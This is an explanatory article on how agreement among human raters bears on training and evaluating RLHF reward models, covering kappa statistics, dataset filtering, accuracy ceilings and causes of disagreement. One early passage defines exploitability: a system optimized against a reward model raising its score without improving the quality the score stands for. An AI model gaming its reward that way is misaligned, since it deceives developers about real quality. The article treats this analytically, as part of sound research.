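# Inter-rater agreement as a predictor of how well a preference can be learned

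## How comparisons train a reward model and how agreement is measured

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives each output of an AI system a score representing how much people would like it. Developers train it on human judgements, most often comparisons in which a rater chooses the better of two outputs for the same prompt or task. They then use the scores to train a second system, such as a chatbot or a simulated robot. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

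Inter-rater agreement is the extent to which raters make the same choices, and it is much higher for some kinds of output than for others. Developers can measure it before training a model, using only a sample of outputs that two or more people have judged. If it predicted how well a reward model could learn a given preference, developers would know in advance which preferences they could leave to a reward model. But published work uses "agreement" for several different statistics, and one round of data collection gave a figure of 0.49 before filtering and 0.84 after.

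### From a comparison to a score

Developers collect comparisons because people and models can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one, as Lambert explains in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF. If both answers are wrong, the rater picks the one that is less wrong.

Suppose the prompt asks why the sky is blue. Answer A explains that air molecules scatter short wavelengths more than long ones, answer B says vaguely that it is all physics, and the rater chooses A. She may record her preference on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, or on an eight-point scale that forces her to favor one answer. In most projects, the developers then keep only the fact that she preferred A, not how strongly.

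To get from such facts to scores, they need an assumption about how scores produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each output has a hidden strength *p*, and a rater chooses A over B with probability *p*_A / (*p*_A + *p*_B). If each strength is written as e^*r*, where *r* is the score, this becomes

P(A over B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

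where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the two scores matters. This difference is the reward margin, and adding ten points to both scores leaves it unchanged. A margin of 0 means an even chance, a margin of 1 means that A wins 73% of the time, and a margin of 3 means 95%.

The reward model itself is commonly a language model with one extra layer, which turns the model's reading of a prompt and an output into a single number. Lambert, in *IFT, Reward Models, & Rejection Sampling*, a lecture from his course, derives the quantity that training makes as small as possible, the loss:

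L = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

If the model scores A one point above B, the loss is 0.31 when the rater chooses A and 1.31 when she chooses B. Training on each comparison raises the chosen response's score relative to the other's, and the change is larger when the current scores made that choice less likely.

Suppose many raters judge the same pair, and let the vote share *v* be the fraction who choose A. The average loss is lowest when σ(margin) = *v*, so the best margin is log(*v* / (1 − *v*)). A vote share of 75% gives a margin of 1.1, and a share of 95% gives 2.9. A unanimous vote has no best margin, because the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so the scores move apart until training stops. In principle, the margins of a reward model that learns from every vote reflect how much the raters agree. In practice, the model seldom gets more than a few votes on a pair. Often it gets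 only one, because developers usually pass on only the majority label, the choice that most of the raters made, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues note in *Diverging Preferences* (2025).

Lambert calls the Bradley-Terry model "a useful approximation, not a law of nature". It treats a 60–40 split as a sign that two outputs are close in quality, but the split might equally come from two groups of raters with firm and opposite tastes. The loss also ignores how strongly a rater felt, though this is easy to fix. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) multiplied the loss by the strength of the preference, from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better". Their reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, a public test, rose from 91.5% to 92.7%.

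Once trained, a reward model can score outputs that no person has looked at. The simplest use is best-of-N selection, which generates N outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. Rejection sampling also trains the system on the outputs selected this way. Reinforcement learning adjusts the system over many rounds to raise its average score, minus a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. All three methods favour high-scoring outputs, including those scored high by mistake.

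### Agreement rate and kappa

The simplest statistic is the agreement rate, the share of comparisons on which two raters make the same choice. With more than two raters, it is the share of rater pairs that make the same choice. If three of four raters choose A, three of the six pairs agree, so a 75% majority gives an agreement rate of 50%.

An abstract could report very different figures as "human agreement" depending on how ties are counted. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), a study of AI systems that propose research ideas, human judges gave the same verdict on 44.0% of comparisons. The figure rises to 90.0% if comparisons where only one judge called a tie also count as agreement.

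The agreement rate has a further weakness: some agreement comes about by luck. Artstein (2017), in *Inter-annotator Agreement*, gives the example of people searching a text of 19,000 words for the roughly 200 that describe the renaming of a gene. Two searchers who marked entirely different sets of 200 words would still agree on about 98% of the text. The standard remedy is a family of coefficients called kappa, all of the form

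κ = (A_o − A_e) / (1 − A_e)

where A_o is the observed agreement and A_e is the agreement one would expect by chance. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is at chance level. For the two searchers it comes out slightly below 0.

Chance-corrected agreement coefficients differ in how they calculate A_e, the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two raters judge the same 50 pairs. Both choose the left output on 20 pairs, both choose the right on 15, and they split on the other 15, so they agree 70% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which applies to two raters, uses each rater's own rate of choosing left or right. One rater chose left 50% of the time and the other 60%, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 50%, and kappa is 0.40. Fleiss' kappa, which works for any number of raters, pools all the votes. Left received 55 of the 100 votes, so chance agreement is 0.55² + 0.45² =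 50.5%, and kappa is 0.39. The two values are close here, but Artstein warns that the coefficients are not interchangeable and that authors should say which one they mean.

The level of chance agreement can affect kappa more than anything the raters do. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) had four AI judges label 2,400 answers to legal questions. The judges marked whether each answer attempted the question. For the 1,139 that did, they also marked whether the answer was faithful to the legal passages supplied with the question, whether it was correct and whether it was complete. The last column below shows kappa recomputed with chance agreement set to 50% throughout.

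| Judgement | Agreement rate | Expected by chance | Fleiss' kappa | Kappa if chance were 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempted or not | 99.9% | 50.1% | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Faithfulness | 84.3% | 74.7% | 0.379 | 0.69 |
| Correctness | 94.2% | 74.7% | 0.771 | 0.88 |
| Completeness | 91.5% | 69.4% | 0.722 | 0.83 |

For faithfulness, kappa is (0.843 − 0.747) / (1 − 0.747) = 0.379. Chance agreement is so high because 86% of the labels were "fully supported", and two judges who gave that label at random 86% of the time would usually match. At this level of chance agreement, each additional percentage point of observed agreement raises kappa by about 0.04, compared with 0.02 when chance agreement is 50%. This is how a ten-point gap in agreement between faithfulness and correctness becomes a gap of 0.39 in kappa.

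The low kappa still means that the judges agreed poorly on which answers were unfaithful, even though they gave most answers the same label. Whether this harms a reward model depends on how the labels are used. Franzone and colleagues turned theirs into 1,220 preferred-and-rejected pairs. When they rebuilt these pairs from the independent judges' labels, 91.7% kept the same preferred answer and only 1.2% reversed. Faithfulness had decided only 169 of the pairs. Another 957 depended on whether the answer attempted the question, and the judges almost never disagreed about that.

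For ordinary comparisons, the chance level is near 50% if the outputs appear in random order and raters cannot call a tie. Kappa is then twice the agreement rate minus one, so 75% agreement gives a kappa of 0.5. But the chance level also depends on how the labels are recorded. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) reports that AI judges comparing answers from pairs of models agreed 78% of the time, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.39. A chance level of 50% would have given a kappa of 0.56, so the actual chance level must have been around 64%, though this estimate is rough because the published figures are averages over many conditions. It was probably higher because one model in each pair tended to win and the labels recorded the winner by name.

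A single kappa for a mixed dataset can also mislead in the other direction, by hiding low agreement on part of the data. Artstein describes four people who rated how coherent a computer character's replies were. Their agreement, measured with a close relative of Fleiss' kappa, was 0.786 overall and 0.794 on replies that addressed the question, but only 0.097 on the evasive replies that made up half the data. The raters agreed that evasions were less coherent than answers, but agreed little on how to rank the evasions themselves. Comparing agreement across domains therefore requires a separate figure for each domain.

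### What filtering does to the published figure

Quadratic-weighted kappa measures agreement between raters who give scores. It weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a disagreement between 0 and 4 counts sixteen times as much as one between 0 and 1. Kappa equals 1 minus the ratio of the observed weighted disagreement to the weighted disagreement expected by chance.

NVIDIA used this statistic to measure agreement in HelpSteer2, a public dataset that many developers have used to train reward models. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) asked at least three people to score each response from 0 to 4 for helpfulness and four other qualities, and added two more raters when the first three scores were far apart. Kappa for helpfulness was initially 0.465. The team then clarified the guidelines, removed raters who often disagreed with the others, and kept only the three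 closest scores for each response, which raised kappa to 0.706. Dropping the roughly 10% of samples on which those three scores still differed by more than two points raised it to 0.791. In total, the team excluded about half of the annotations.

Keeping only the closest scores can remove mistakes. In conference slides on the dataset, Wang, Dong and colleagues give the example of five scores of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 4. The plain average is 0.8, and the lone 4 is quite likely a slip. But keeping the raters who agree raises agreement even if they are guessing. If five people choose between two outputs by tossing coins, at least three will make the same choice, so keeping the closest three will always produce perfect agreement.

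Zhang and colleagues later reanalyzed HelpSteer2 with all the annotations restored and reported a kappa of 0.389. This figure and the published 0.791 measure different quantities, so the lower one does not correct the higher. The 0.791 measures agreement on the helpfulness score of a single response after filtering, whereas the 0.389 measures agreement, without filtering, on preferences they derived by subtracting one response's score from the other's. Subtraction alone should lower agreement somewhat, because the difference carries the errors of both scores while any quality the two responses share cancels out.

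*HelpSteer2-Preference* offers a fairer test of filtering because it measures agreement on the same quantity before and after. Raters of the same prompts and responses stated their preferences directly, on a scale from −3 to 3. Wang and colleagues found a kappa of 0.489 in the raw preferences. It rose to 0.843 after they kept the three most similar votes for each task and removed the tasks on which those votes still spread widely. It reached 0.878 after they also dropped the 22% of samples whose average preference rounded to zero. Many of the dropped samples were presumably pairs of nearly equal quality, on which any rater is likely to waver. Computational linguists commonly treat a kappa above 0.8 as reliable, and these preferences pass that mark only after filtering. The unfiltered figure of 0.489 is the relevant one for judging how far people agree about helpfulness.

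### When the same rater judges twice

Some apparent disagreement between raters comes from individual raters being inconsistent. Researchers measure this by showing a rater the same pair again after a delay. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember their users, ten people repeated 75 comparisons in total after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. They chose the same side 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% for the 46 comparisons where they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6% for the 29 where they had called it "slightly better". With so few comparisons, that gap could be luck, though it is in the expected direction. The overall rate is low given that the raters were judging answers to their own questions. It also matters for the accuracy ceiling, the highest accuracy any model could reach against a given set of labels.

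Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that a rater who chooses differently when shown the same comparison again may have had no preference to report. This inconsistency doesn't simply average out. When the researchers removed the least consistent raters from their data, the majority label for harm flipped on 18.6% of prompts. But a consistent rater may still not be measuring what the developers intended, for example if she always takes "helpful" to mean "informative". Artstein makes the same point about agreement between people, which he calls necessary but not sufficient for correct labels.

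Despite those limits, agreement might predict a reward model's accuracy, generalization and exploitability. Accuracy here means preference accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons (ones kept out of training) in which the model scores the chosen output higher. Guessing would give 50%. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert calls this measure "a proxy for a proxy", because a more accurate reward model need not train a better system. Generalization is how well that accuracy holds on prompts, outputs or raters unlike those in the training data. Franzone and colleagues, for example, trained mainly on the criminal law of the Australian state of Victoria and tested on American housing statutes. Exploitability is how easily a system optimized against the reward model can raise its score without improving the quality the score stands for.

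## What agreement implies about the highest accuracy a model can reach

Researchers often treat the agreement rate as an upper limit on accuracy. They reason that if two people make the same choice only 63% of the time, a model can't be expected to match people more often than that. Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, quoted six papers that make this claim, some by leading researchers in language processing. None of the six cited a source for it, and a professional literature search service could not find one either. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency is Key*, note that researchers still frequently use agreement as an upper bound on model performance.

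When raters choose between two outputs, the highest accuracy a model can reach may be as low as the rate at which two raters agree, but no lower, so the agreement rate is not an upper limit on accuracy. When two raters disagree, either of them may have made the less common choice. A model that always makes the more common choice is wrong only when the one rater it is compared with makes the less common choice.

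### The range of ceilings that an agreement rate allows

Take one pair of outputs, and let *q* be the larger of the two vote shares, so that *q* lies between 0.5 and 1. Two raters drawn at random both choose the favorite with probability *q*², and both choose the other output with probability (1 − *q*)². They therefore agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)². A perfect model knows which output is the favorite and always chooses it, so it matches a random rater with probability *q*. The model's advantage is

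q − [q² + (1 − q)²] = (1 − q)(2q − 1)

which is never negative. If 80% of people prefer one output, two raters agree 68% of the time and the model matches a rater 80% of the time. The advantage disappears only when the vote is unanimous or exactly even.

To extend this to a whole dataset, let *d* = 2*q* − 1 be the favorite's lead, which runs from 0 for an even vote to 1 for a unanimous one. Let *A* be the agreement rate over all pairs and *C* the accuracy ceiling against a single random rater. Then

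2A − 1 = the average of d²

2C − 1 = the average of d

A number between 0 and 1 is never smaller than its own square, so *C* is at least *A*. And the square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, which limits *C* from above:

A ≤ C ≤ (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

The accuracy ceiling equals the agreement rate when raters are either unanimous or evenly split on every pair. It reaches the upper limit when every pair has the same *q*.

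Statisticians have known the upper limit in another form since the 1960s. The nearest-neighbor rule labels a new case by copying the label of the most similar known case. With unlimited data, that case is practically identical to the new one, so the rule is predicting one rater's choice from another's. Its error rate therefore approaches the rate at which two raters disagree. *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination* (Devroye, 1981) gives two proofs that this error rate is at most 2*R*(1 − *R*), where *R* is the lowest possible error rate. Substituting 1 − *A* for the disagreement rate and 1 − *C* for *R* gives the limit above. A model that copies one rater has accuracy *A*, and it can do better only by pooling the choices of many raters.

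If raters agree 90% of the time, the highest accuracy a model can reach is between 90% and 94.7%. If they agree 75% of the time, it is between 75% and 85.4%. The range is widest, at 12.5 percentage points, when agreement is 62.5%. People agree at roughly that rate on many questions of helpfulness, so the agreement rate is least informative about the ceiling for those questions.

The derivation assumes that raters come from one population, choose independently and cannot call a tie, and that the model is not given the rater's identity. If it is, the ceiling depends on how consistent each person is, and the same formula applies with *A* replaced by the rate at which raters repeat their own choices. In the study of chatbots with memory described earlier, that rate was 68.0%, so a model that always predicted the choice each rater was more likely to make could match their new choices between 68%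 and 80% of the time.

Abercrombie and colleagues measured both rates by having 16 people label 50 texts for each of four tasks, then label the same texts again two weeks later. The researchers chose texts on which earlier raters had disagreed. When judging whether a text was offensive, people agreed with each other 68.3% of the time and with themselves 74.4% of the time. Under the formula, the highest possible accuracy is between 68% and 80% for a model that treats all raters alike, and between 74% and 85% for one that knows each rater. The ranges overlap, so these figures don't show how much knowing the rater would help.

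A reward model gives each output a single score, which also limits its accuracy in a way the formula leaves out. Majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of scores can reproduce such a cycle. In *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), panels of five professional designers compared images from four generators. Their majority preferences formed a cycle on between 6% and 15% of prompts, depending on the criterion. Some of those cycles are presumably due to chance, since each panel had only five voters.

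### What 63% agreement permits

Anthropic once reported 63% agreement between its researchers and its crowdworkers. Two very different datasets would produce that rate. In a uniform dataset, every pair has one option that 75.5% of people prefer. In a split dataset, people are unanimous on 26% of pairs and choose at random in the rest. The table shows how often a perfect model would match three kinds of label.

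| Label that the model has to match | Uniform dataset | Split dataset |
|---|---|---|
| One random rater's choice | 75.5% | 63% |
| Majority of three raters | 85% | 63% |
| Majority of five raters | 90% | 63% |

In the uniform dataset, three raters produce a majority for the favorite with probability *q*³ + 3*q*²(1 − *q*), which is 85%. Larger panels make these labels more predictable because raters who depart from the favorite are more often outvoted. Larger panels don't help in the split dataset, because when each rater is equally likely to choose either option, the majority is too.

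Suppose a developer reports a preference accuracy of 63% against single raters. That is the highest accuracy a model can reach on the split dataset, but it is 12.5 points below the highest possible on the uniform dataset. An accuracy of 70% would still leave some room for improvement on the uniform dataset. On the split dataset it would exceed the maximum, and the most likely explanation would be that test comparisons had leaked into the training data.

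Comparisons between models have the same problem if the labels differ. In the uniform dataset, a model that scores 78% against the majority vote of three raters picks the favorite in 90% of pairs. A model that scores 72% against single raters picks it in 93%, so the model with the lower reported accuracy is better. An accuracy figure is hard to interpret unless the developer says how many raters labeled each pair and whether anyone removed pairs on which raters disagreed.

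Some questions have an answer that does not depend on the raters, such as whether a program runs correctly. If each rater independently finds the right answer 75.5% of the time, the labels look just like those of the uniform dataset. A model with 100% accuracy against the truth would still match only 75.5% of single choices. The raters' disagreement would therefore limit only how well anyone could measure the model's accuracy.

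*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) considers cases where a true answer exists but nobody can observe it. It proves that accuracy against combined human votes can serve as a lower bound on accuracy against the truth. This cannot be guaranteed when the model makes the same mistakes as the raters. If most raters prefer a confident wrong answer and the model has learned to choose it too, its accuracy against their votes will be higher than its accuracy against the truth. Reidsma and Carletta's simulation of patterned disagreement, described later, depends on this kind of error.

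### Models that outperform human agreement

In *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) tested the claim with simulated raters. Each item was a single number *x*, drawn from a bell curve centered on zero, and a rater labeled it positive with probability σ(*x*). Two raters split 1,000 training items evenly, and both labeled the same 100 test items. The team then fitted a logistic regression to the training labels and repeated the procedure 100 times.

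The model's F1 score against the raters averaged 0.67, while the raters averaged only 0.58 against each other. F1 combines the share of the model's positive labels that a rater also gave with the share of the rater's positive labels that the model also gave. The corresponding kappas were about 0.35 and 0.16. With chance agreement at 50%, a kappa of 0.16 means the raters agreed 58% of the time, and the bounds derived above then put the highest possible accuracy between 58% and 70%. The model's kappa corresponds to an accuracy of about 67.5%, which is within that range.

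Over the 100 repetitions, agreement between the raters had a correlation of 0.48 with the model's performance. Richie and colleagues conclude that agreement predicts performance even though it doesn't limit it. But the task and the raters' tendencies were the same in every repetition, so all the variation came from chance. When a rater happened to make the more common choice on most test items, she matched both the other rater and the model more often. The correlation therefore cannot show whether greater agreement about one kind of preference helps a model learn it better.

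A second experiment covered 54 combinations of conditions, varying how consistent the raters were and how far apart they set their thresholds for a positive label. In some, a second variable hidden from the model influenced the raters, and in some, the model drew its labels at random from its predicted probabilities. The model fell below human agreement in eight combinations. All eight had the hidden variable, and seven also had the random draws. In the eighth, the raters were highly consistent and had identical thresholds, and the hidden variable had half the weight of the visible one.

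A model that draws its answers at random from the correct vote shares behaves exactly like another rater, so its accuracy is *A*, and any further error lowers it. Reward models avoid the loss from random draws because they always favor the output with the higher score. The more realistic danger for them is missing information, since a rater may run a program or look up a reference, while the reward model has only the text.

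When one rater labeled items positive more readily than the other, the model learned a threshold between theirs. This widened the margin by which its agreement with each rater exceeded their agreement with each other. The model also exceeded human agreement in the combination that the team considered realistic, with a kappa of 0.61, slightly different thresholds and a hidden variable of minor weight.

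Boguslav and Cohen found 20 real systems, described in six papers, that also outperformed human agreement, on tasks such as finding medical terms in clinical notes and detecting heart attacks from health records. The median score was 0.836 for the systems, and the median agreement between raters was 0.75. Some of the systems' apparent advantage may come from the choice of metrics, because researchers typically compare a system's F1 with the raters' kappa. The two are equivalent when chance agreement is near zero, as when people mark phrases in a long text. When chance agreement is higher, kappa's correction for it lowers only the human figure.

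One of the 20 systems detected lies in recordings of real trials, where people do only slightly better than chance and kappa was between 0.01 and 0.20. Whether a witness lied does not depend on what raters think, so their disagreement does not limit the accuracy of a model that can learn from the true answers.

Boguslav and Cohen searched for counterexamples, so their 20 systems do not show how often models exceed human agreement. Among the systems that scored below human agreement, the median performance was 0.59, compared with human agreement of 0.76. Across all the systems, agreement and performance had a rank correlation of 0.51. This is better evidence of whether agreement predicts accuracy than the simulated 0.48, because the tasks differed. But many of the systems came from the same few papers, so there are few independent cases.

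### Estimating the ceiling from repeated votes

The agreement rate gives only a range for the accuracy ceiling, and narrowing that range takes several votes on each pair. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (Ishida, Yamane and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to estimate the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any model could reach, directly from those votes. For a two-way choice, the estimate is the smaller vote share averaged across pairs, and the accuracy ceiling is 1 minus that average. The method requires only the votes, without a model or access to the outputs.

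The team tested their estimate of the minimum error on CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which about 50 people labeled each of 10,000 small photographs. They divided the ten categories into two groups in four different ways, for example into animals and artifacts. In all four, the Vision Transformer, an image-recognition model, made fewer errors than the estimated minimum, which should be impossible.

The cause was a mismatch in the labels. The 50 people had judged images shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, but the labels used to score the model came originally from the search terms that had found the full-size images. When Ishida and colleagues scored the model on labels drawn from the 50 people's votes, its error was level with or slightly above the estimated minimum. A ceiling is therefore specific to the raters and the conditions in which they worked. For example, a ceiling estimated from experts' votes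 does not apply to a reward model tested on crowdworkers' choices.

Fifty votes per item is also far more than preference datasets usually have, and with few votes the method overestimates the ceiling. If raters as a whole are evenly split on a pair, no model can do better than 50% on it. But three raters will split two to one three-quarters of the time and agree unanimously otherwise, so the larger vote share averages 75%. With 63% agreement and three votes per pair, the estimated ceiling is 81.5%, six points above the highest value that the agreement rate allows. In general, three votes per pair give an estimate of (1 + *A*)/2, where *A* is the agreement rate, and this exceeds the true upper limit whenever agreement is less than perfect.

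Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, worked out how large this bias can be. With *m* votes on a pair, the estimated error is on average too low by no more than the smaller of two quantities:

q(1 − q) / (m(2q − 1)) and √(π / 2m)

The first applies to clear pairs and shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of votes. At *q* = 0.95, five votes guarantee a bias of at most about 1.1 points. The second applies to close pairs, whose items are nearly equal in quality, and shrinks only in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of votes. Even with 50 votes, an exactly even pair appears to have a ceiling of 55.6%. Preference data contain many close pairs, so they need more votes than photographs of cats and trucks do.

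Ushio and colleagues show that a language model's stated confidence can be a misleading substitute for votes even when it is perfectly calibrated, meaning that things it rates 70% likely happen 70% of the time. For example, if the left output won half the time, a judge that gave it a 50% chance in every pair would be calibrated. The accuracy ceiling estimated from that judge's confidence would be 50%, however clear the preferences were.

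The TASTE dataset shows how the bias can affect a published ceiling. The five designers were unanimous on 17.3% of pairs, split four to one on 36.1% and three to two on 46.6%. Zhu and colleagues took the average majority share, 74.1%, as the "single-rater ceiling" for their models. This figure includes each designer's own vote in the majority she is compared with, so five designers tossing coins would score 68.75%. The same splits give an agreement rate of 57.6%, so a model could match a new designer at most 69.5% of the time.

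But Zhu and colleagues scored their models against the majority vote of the five designers, and the ceiling for that label could be as high as 83%. Their figure of 74.1% is therefore too high a ceiling for matching one designer and may be too low for matching the panel. Someone who follows their advice to suspect any accuracy above 78% could reject a sound result.

A safer calculation predicts each designer's choice from the votes of the other four, counting a tie as half a success. For these splits it gives 60.2%. No prediction method can beat the ceiling on average, so 60.2% is a lower bound, and the ceiling for matching one designer should lie between about 60% and 69.5%. The best model that Zhu and colleagues trained scored 61.1%, but that score measures agreement with the panel's majority, so it is not directly comparable with this range.

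Another approach uses the votes on all the pairs to help estimate the true vote share for each one. If most votes in a dataset are close, a three-to-zero result probably reflects some luck, and the true share may be nearer 80% than 100%. Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020), in *Scruples*, use this idea to estimate what they call the BEST score, the score of an oracle that knows the true vote shares for each item but not how the particular raters voted. They assume that the true shares follow a Dirichlet distribution, a flexible family of curves, and fit it to all the votes in the dataset. For each item, they then work out which shares are plausible given its votes and average the oracle's score over them.

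They applied the method to two sets of ethical judgments, scoring with F1 averaged over the possible verdicts. On 10,000 pairs of short actions, where people say which is less ethical, human performance was 0.804 and the BEST score, the estimated ceiling, was 0.846. The top model reached 0.783, about three times as far below the ceiling as below human performance. On 32,000 longer anecdotes from an online forum, human performance was 0.490 and the BEST score was 0.707, so treating human performance as the limit would have hidden most of the room for improvement.

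In simulations with three votes per item, Lourie and colleagues estimated the oracle's accuracy to within 1.1% of its true value. But those simulations drew the true shares from the same family of curves that the method assumes, and three votes per item are not enough to check that assumption. For a two-way choice where *q* is the true share favoring one option, the chance that three raters are unanimous is 1 − 3*q*(1 − *q*), and the chance that two agree is 1 − 2*q*(1 − *q*). Both depend on the same quantity, *q*(1 − *q*), so a third vote makes the agreement rate more precise but adds no other information about the ceiling.

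In both the uniform and the split dataset, three raters are unanimous on 44.5% of pairs. Fitting a symmetric curve of the assumed kind to either dataset gives a ceiling of about 72%, but the true ceiling is 75.5% for the uniform dataset and 63% for the split one. Telling the two apart requires at least four votes per pair. Five raters would be unanimous on 25% of pairs in the uniform dataset and 31% in the split one, a difference that a few hundred pairs could begin to reveal.

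Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, found the same uncertainty in real data. The data were forum comments labeled by emotion, with an average of 3.4 raters per comment. With seven categories, one standard estimator gave a ceiling of 74% for accuracy against a single rater, and another gave 61%. The model under test had an accuracy of 61%, so it was well short of the first ceiling but had already reached the second. After further corrections for careless labeling, estimates of the share of its errors that no model could avoid ranged from 38% to 103%, which is impossible. The only claim that held under every check was that at least about a third of the errors were unavoidable. The estimates were closer together on another emotion dataset, which had 8.5 raters per text.

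## Why raters disagree

The highest accuracy possible for a model that treats all raters alike depends on how the votes split, not on why. The cause still matters because it determines what would reduce the disagreement. Clearer instructions help if raters have misunderstood the task, but not if they have different preferences.

Most of the disagreement researchers describe has one of four causes. In a close pair, the outputs are so nearly equal that any rater might choose either one. A slip is a mistake the rater would correct on a second look, such as misreading the question. An unstable preference is one the rater forms on the spot, and it shifts with the wording or with whatever comes to mind. Finally, raters can have lasting differences of taste or value, so that one reliably prefers short answers and another long ones.

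Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, use fact-checking to show how repeated judgements help to separate these causes of disagreement. Suppose two raters each judge twice whether vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of fractures. If one says yes both times and the other says no both times, they differ in something lasting, in this case medical knowledge. If one rater says on one day that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is and denies it on another, the cause is probably tiredness or distraction.

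The table shows what each cause should look like in preference data.

| Cause | The same rater judges the pair again | Raters discuss the pair | The rater's choices on similar pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close pair | She often changes her choice | They may settle on a convention | No consistent direction |
| Slip | She usually corrects it | Most of the disagreement disappears | No consistent direction |
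| Unstable preference | She often changes her choice, especially if the wording changes | The result depends on what the discussion brings up | They follow wording or order more than substance |
| Lasting difference | She makes the same choice | The disagreement persists | Consistent direction |

Researchers seldom ask raters to judge the same item more than once. Abercrombie and colleagues searched more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that reported how often raters agreed with themselves.

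### Close pairs

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020), an OpenAI paper on summarizing Reddit posts, provides the best evidence that agreement depends on which pair is being compared. The researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, between two summaries from the same trained model, and about 80% of the time on the easiest, between a summary from an earlier model and one written by a person.

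The researchers judged the same kind of text in both cases, so the difference probably reflects the gap in quality. If all the pairs in each group were equally clear, the favorite would get 77% of the votes in a hard pair and 89% in an easy one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, those shares correspond to reward margins of 1.2 and 2.1.

When the researchers discussed comparisons with each other, agreement rose to about 95%. If most of their disagreements had been firm differences of taste, discussion would probably have resolved fewer of them. But these were colleagues who had drafted the rating instructions together, and people can reach agreement by deferring to each other, so the 95% doesn't show that each dispute had a right answer.

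The project's hired raters agreed with each other 72% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority choice of three raters increased agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. This increase helps to distinguish between the uniform and split datasets described earlier. If every pair were equally clear, and researchers and raters had the same vote shares, the majority of three would match a researcher 78% of the time. If raters were unanimous on some pairs and chose at random on the rest, the majority would do no better than one rater. The observed 77% is close to the uniform case, so most of these pairs probably had a favorite that most raters could recognize.

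*The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) illustrates the extremes of agreement with two pairs of summaries from the same dataset, each with 22 votes. In one pair, both summaries of a post about a road trip ask whether to revisit childhood places or see new ones, and the vote was 11 to 11. In the other, one summary of a post about dating a married man is disjointed and the other is coherent, and all 22 people chose the coherent one.

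Gooding and Mansoor argue that agreement depends strongly on the gap in quality, with raters agreeing more when one response is clearly worse. This is plausible, but they don't measure the gap separately from the votes. The tied vote on the road-trip summaries could reflect indifference, but it could also have come from two groups with firm preferences, one for the shorter summary and one for the summary that adds a question about the best route. Asking the same 22 people again would help to distinguish these explanations, because about half would change their choice if they were all indifferent.

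### Slips

*The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) separates errors, such as lapses of attention, from cases where more than one label is reasonable. The distinction is hard to apply because an error and a considered minority view can produce the same label.

In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to separate mistakes from genuine disagreement by asking raters to review their own work. Four people read 500 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, giving a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, they saw everyone's labels and reasons, including their own, without names, and judged whether each reason made sense.

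The raters upheld 89% of their own labels and reasons. Removing the rest raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa. Mistakes therefore seem to have caused a substantial part of the disagreement, though much remained without them. Keeping only the labels that most of the other raters accepted raised alpha further, to 0.69, but removing unpopular labels raises agreement whether or not they are mistakes.

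Some of the rejected labels may not have been mistakes. In one item, the first sentence says newspaper inserts might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the second says they can cost as much as $5. One rater called this a contradiction because the text mentions cents and not dollars, but later rejected her own reasoning. Two of the other three raters accepted it. The first rater may have corrected a mistake, or changed her mind about a debatable case after reading the others' reasons.

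If all the raters make the same mistake, agreement does not fall. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson and colleagues, 2026) looked for such cases among the HelpSteer2 responses with the top score for helpfulness. An automatic filter flagged 344 of these 8,433 responses as suspicious. Only some of the 344 could be matched with a similar low-scoring response, which gave 70 pairs. An AI judge concluded that in 18 of these pairs both responses had the same flaw, such as an invented citation or a wrong date, despite their opposite scores. The judge found only four such pairs among 70 drawn at random from those the filter had not flagged.

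At least three people had scored each response, so several had presumably missed the same flaw. Song and colleagues suggest that raters favor fluent, well-formatted answers even when the content is false.

### Unstable preferences

People sometimes defend a choice they did not make. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose the better of two chatbot responses and then explain why. The explanation page showed each person the rejected response as their own choice four times. Participants failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the other response, which wrongly describes Lucifer as a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

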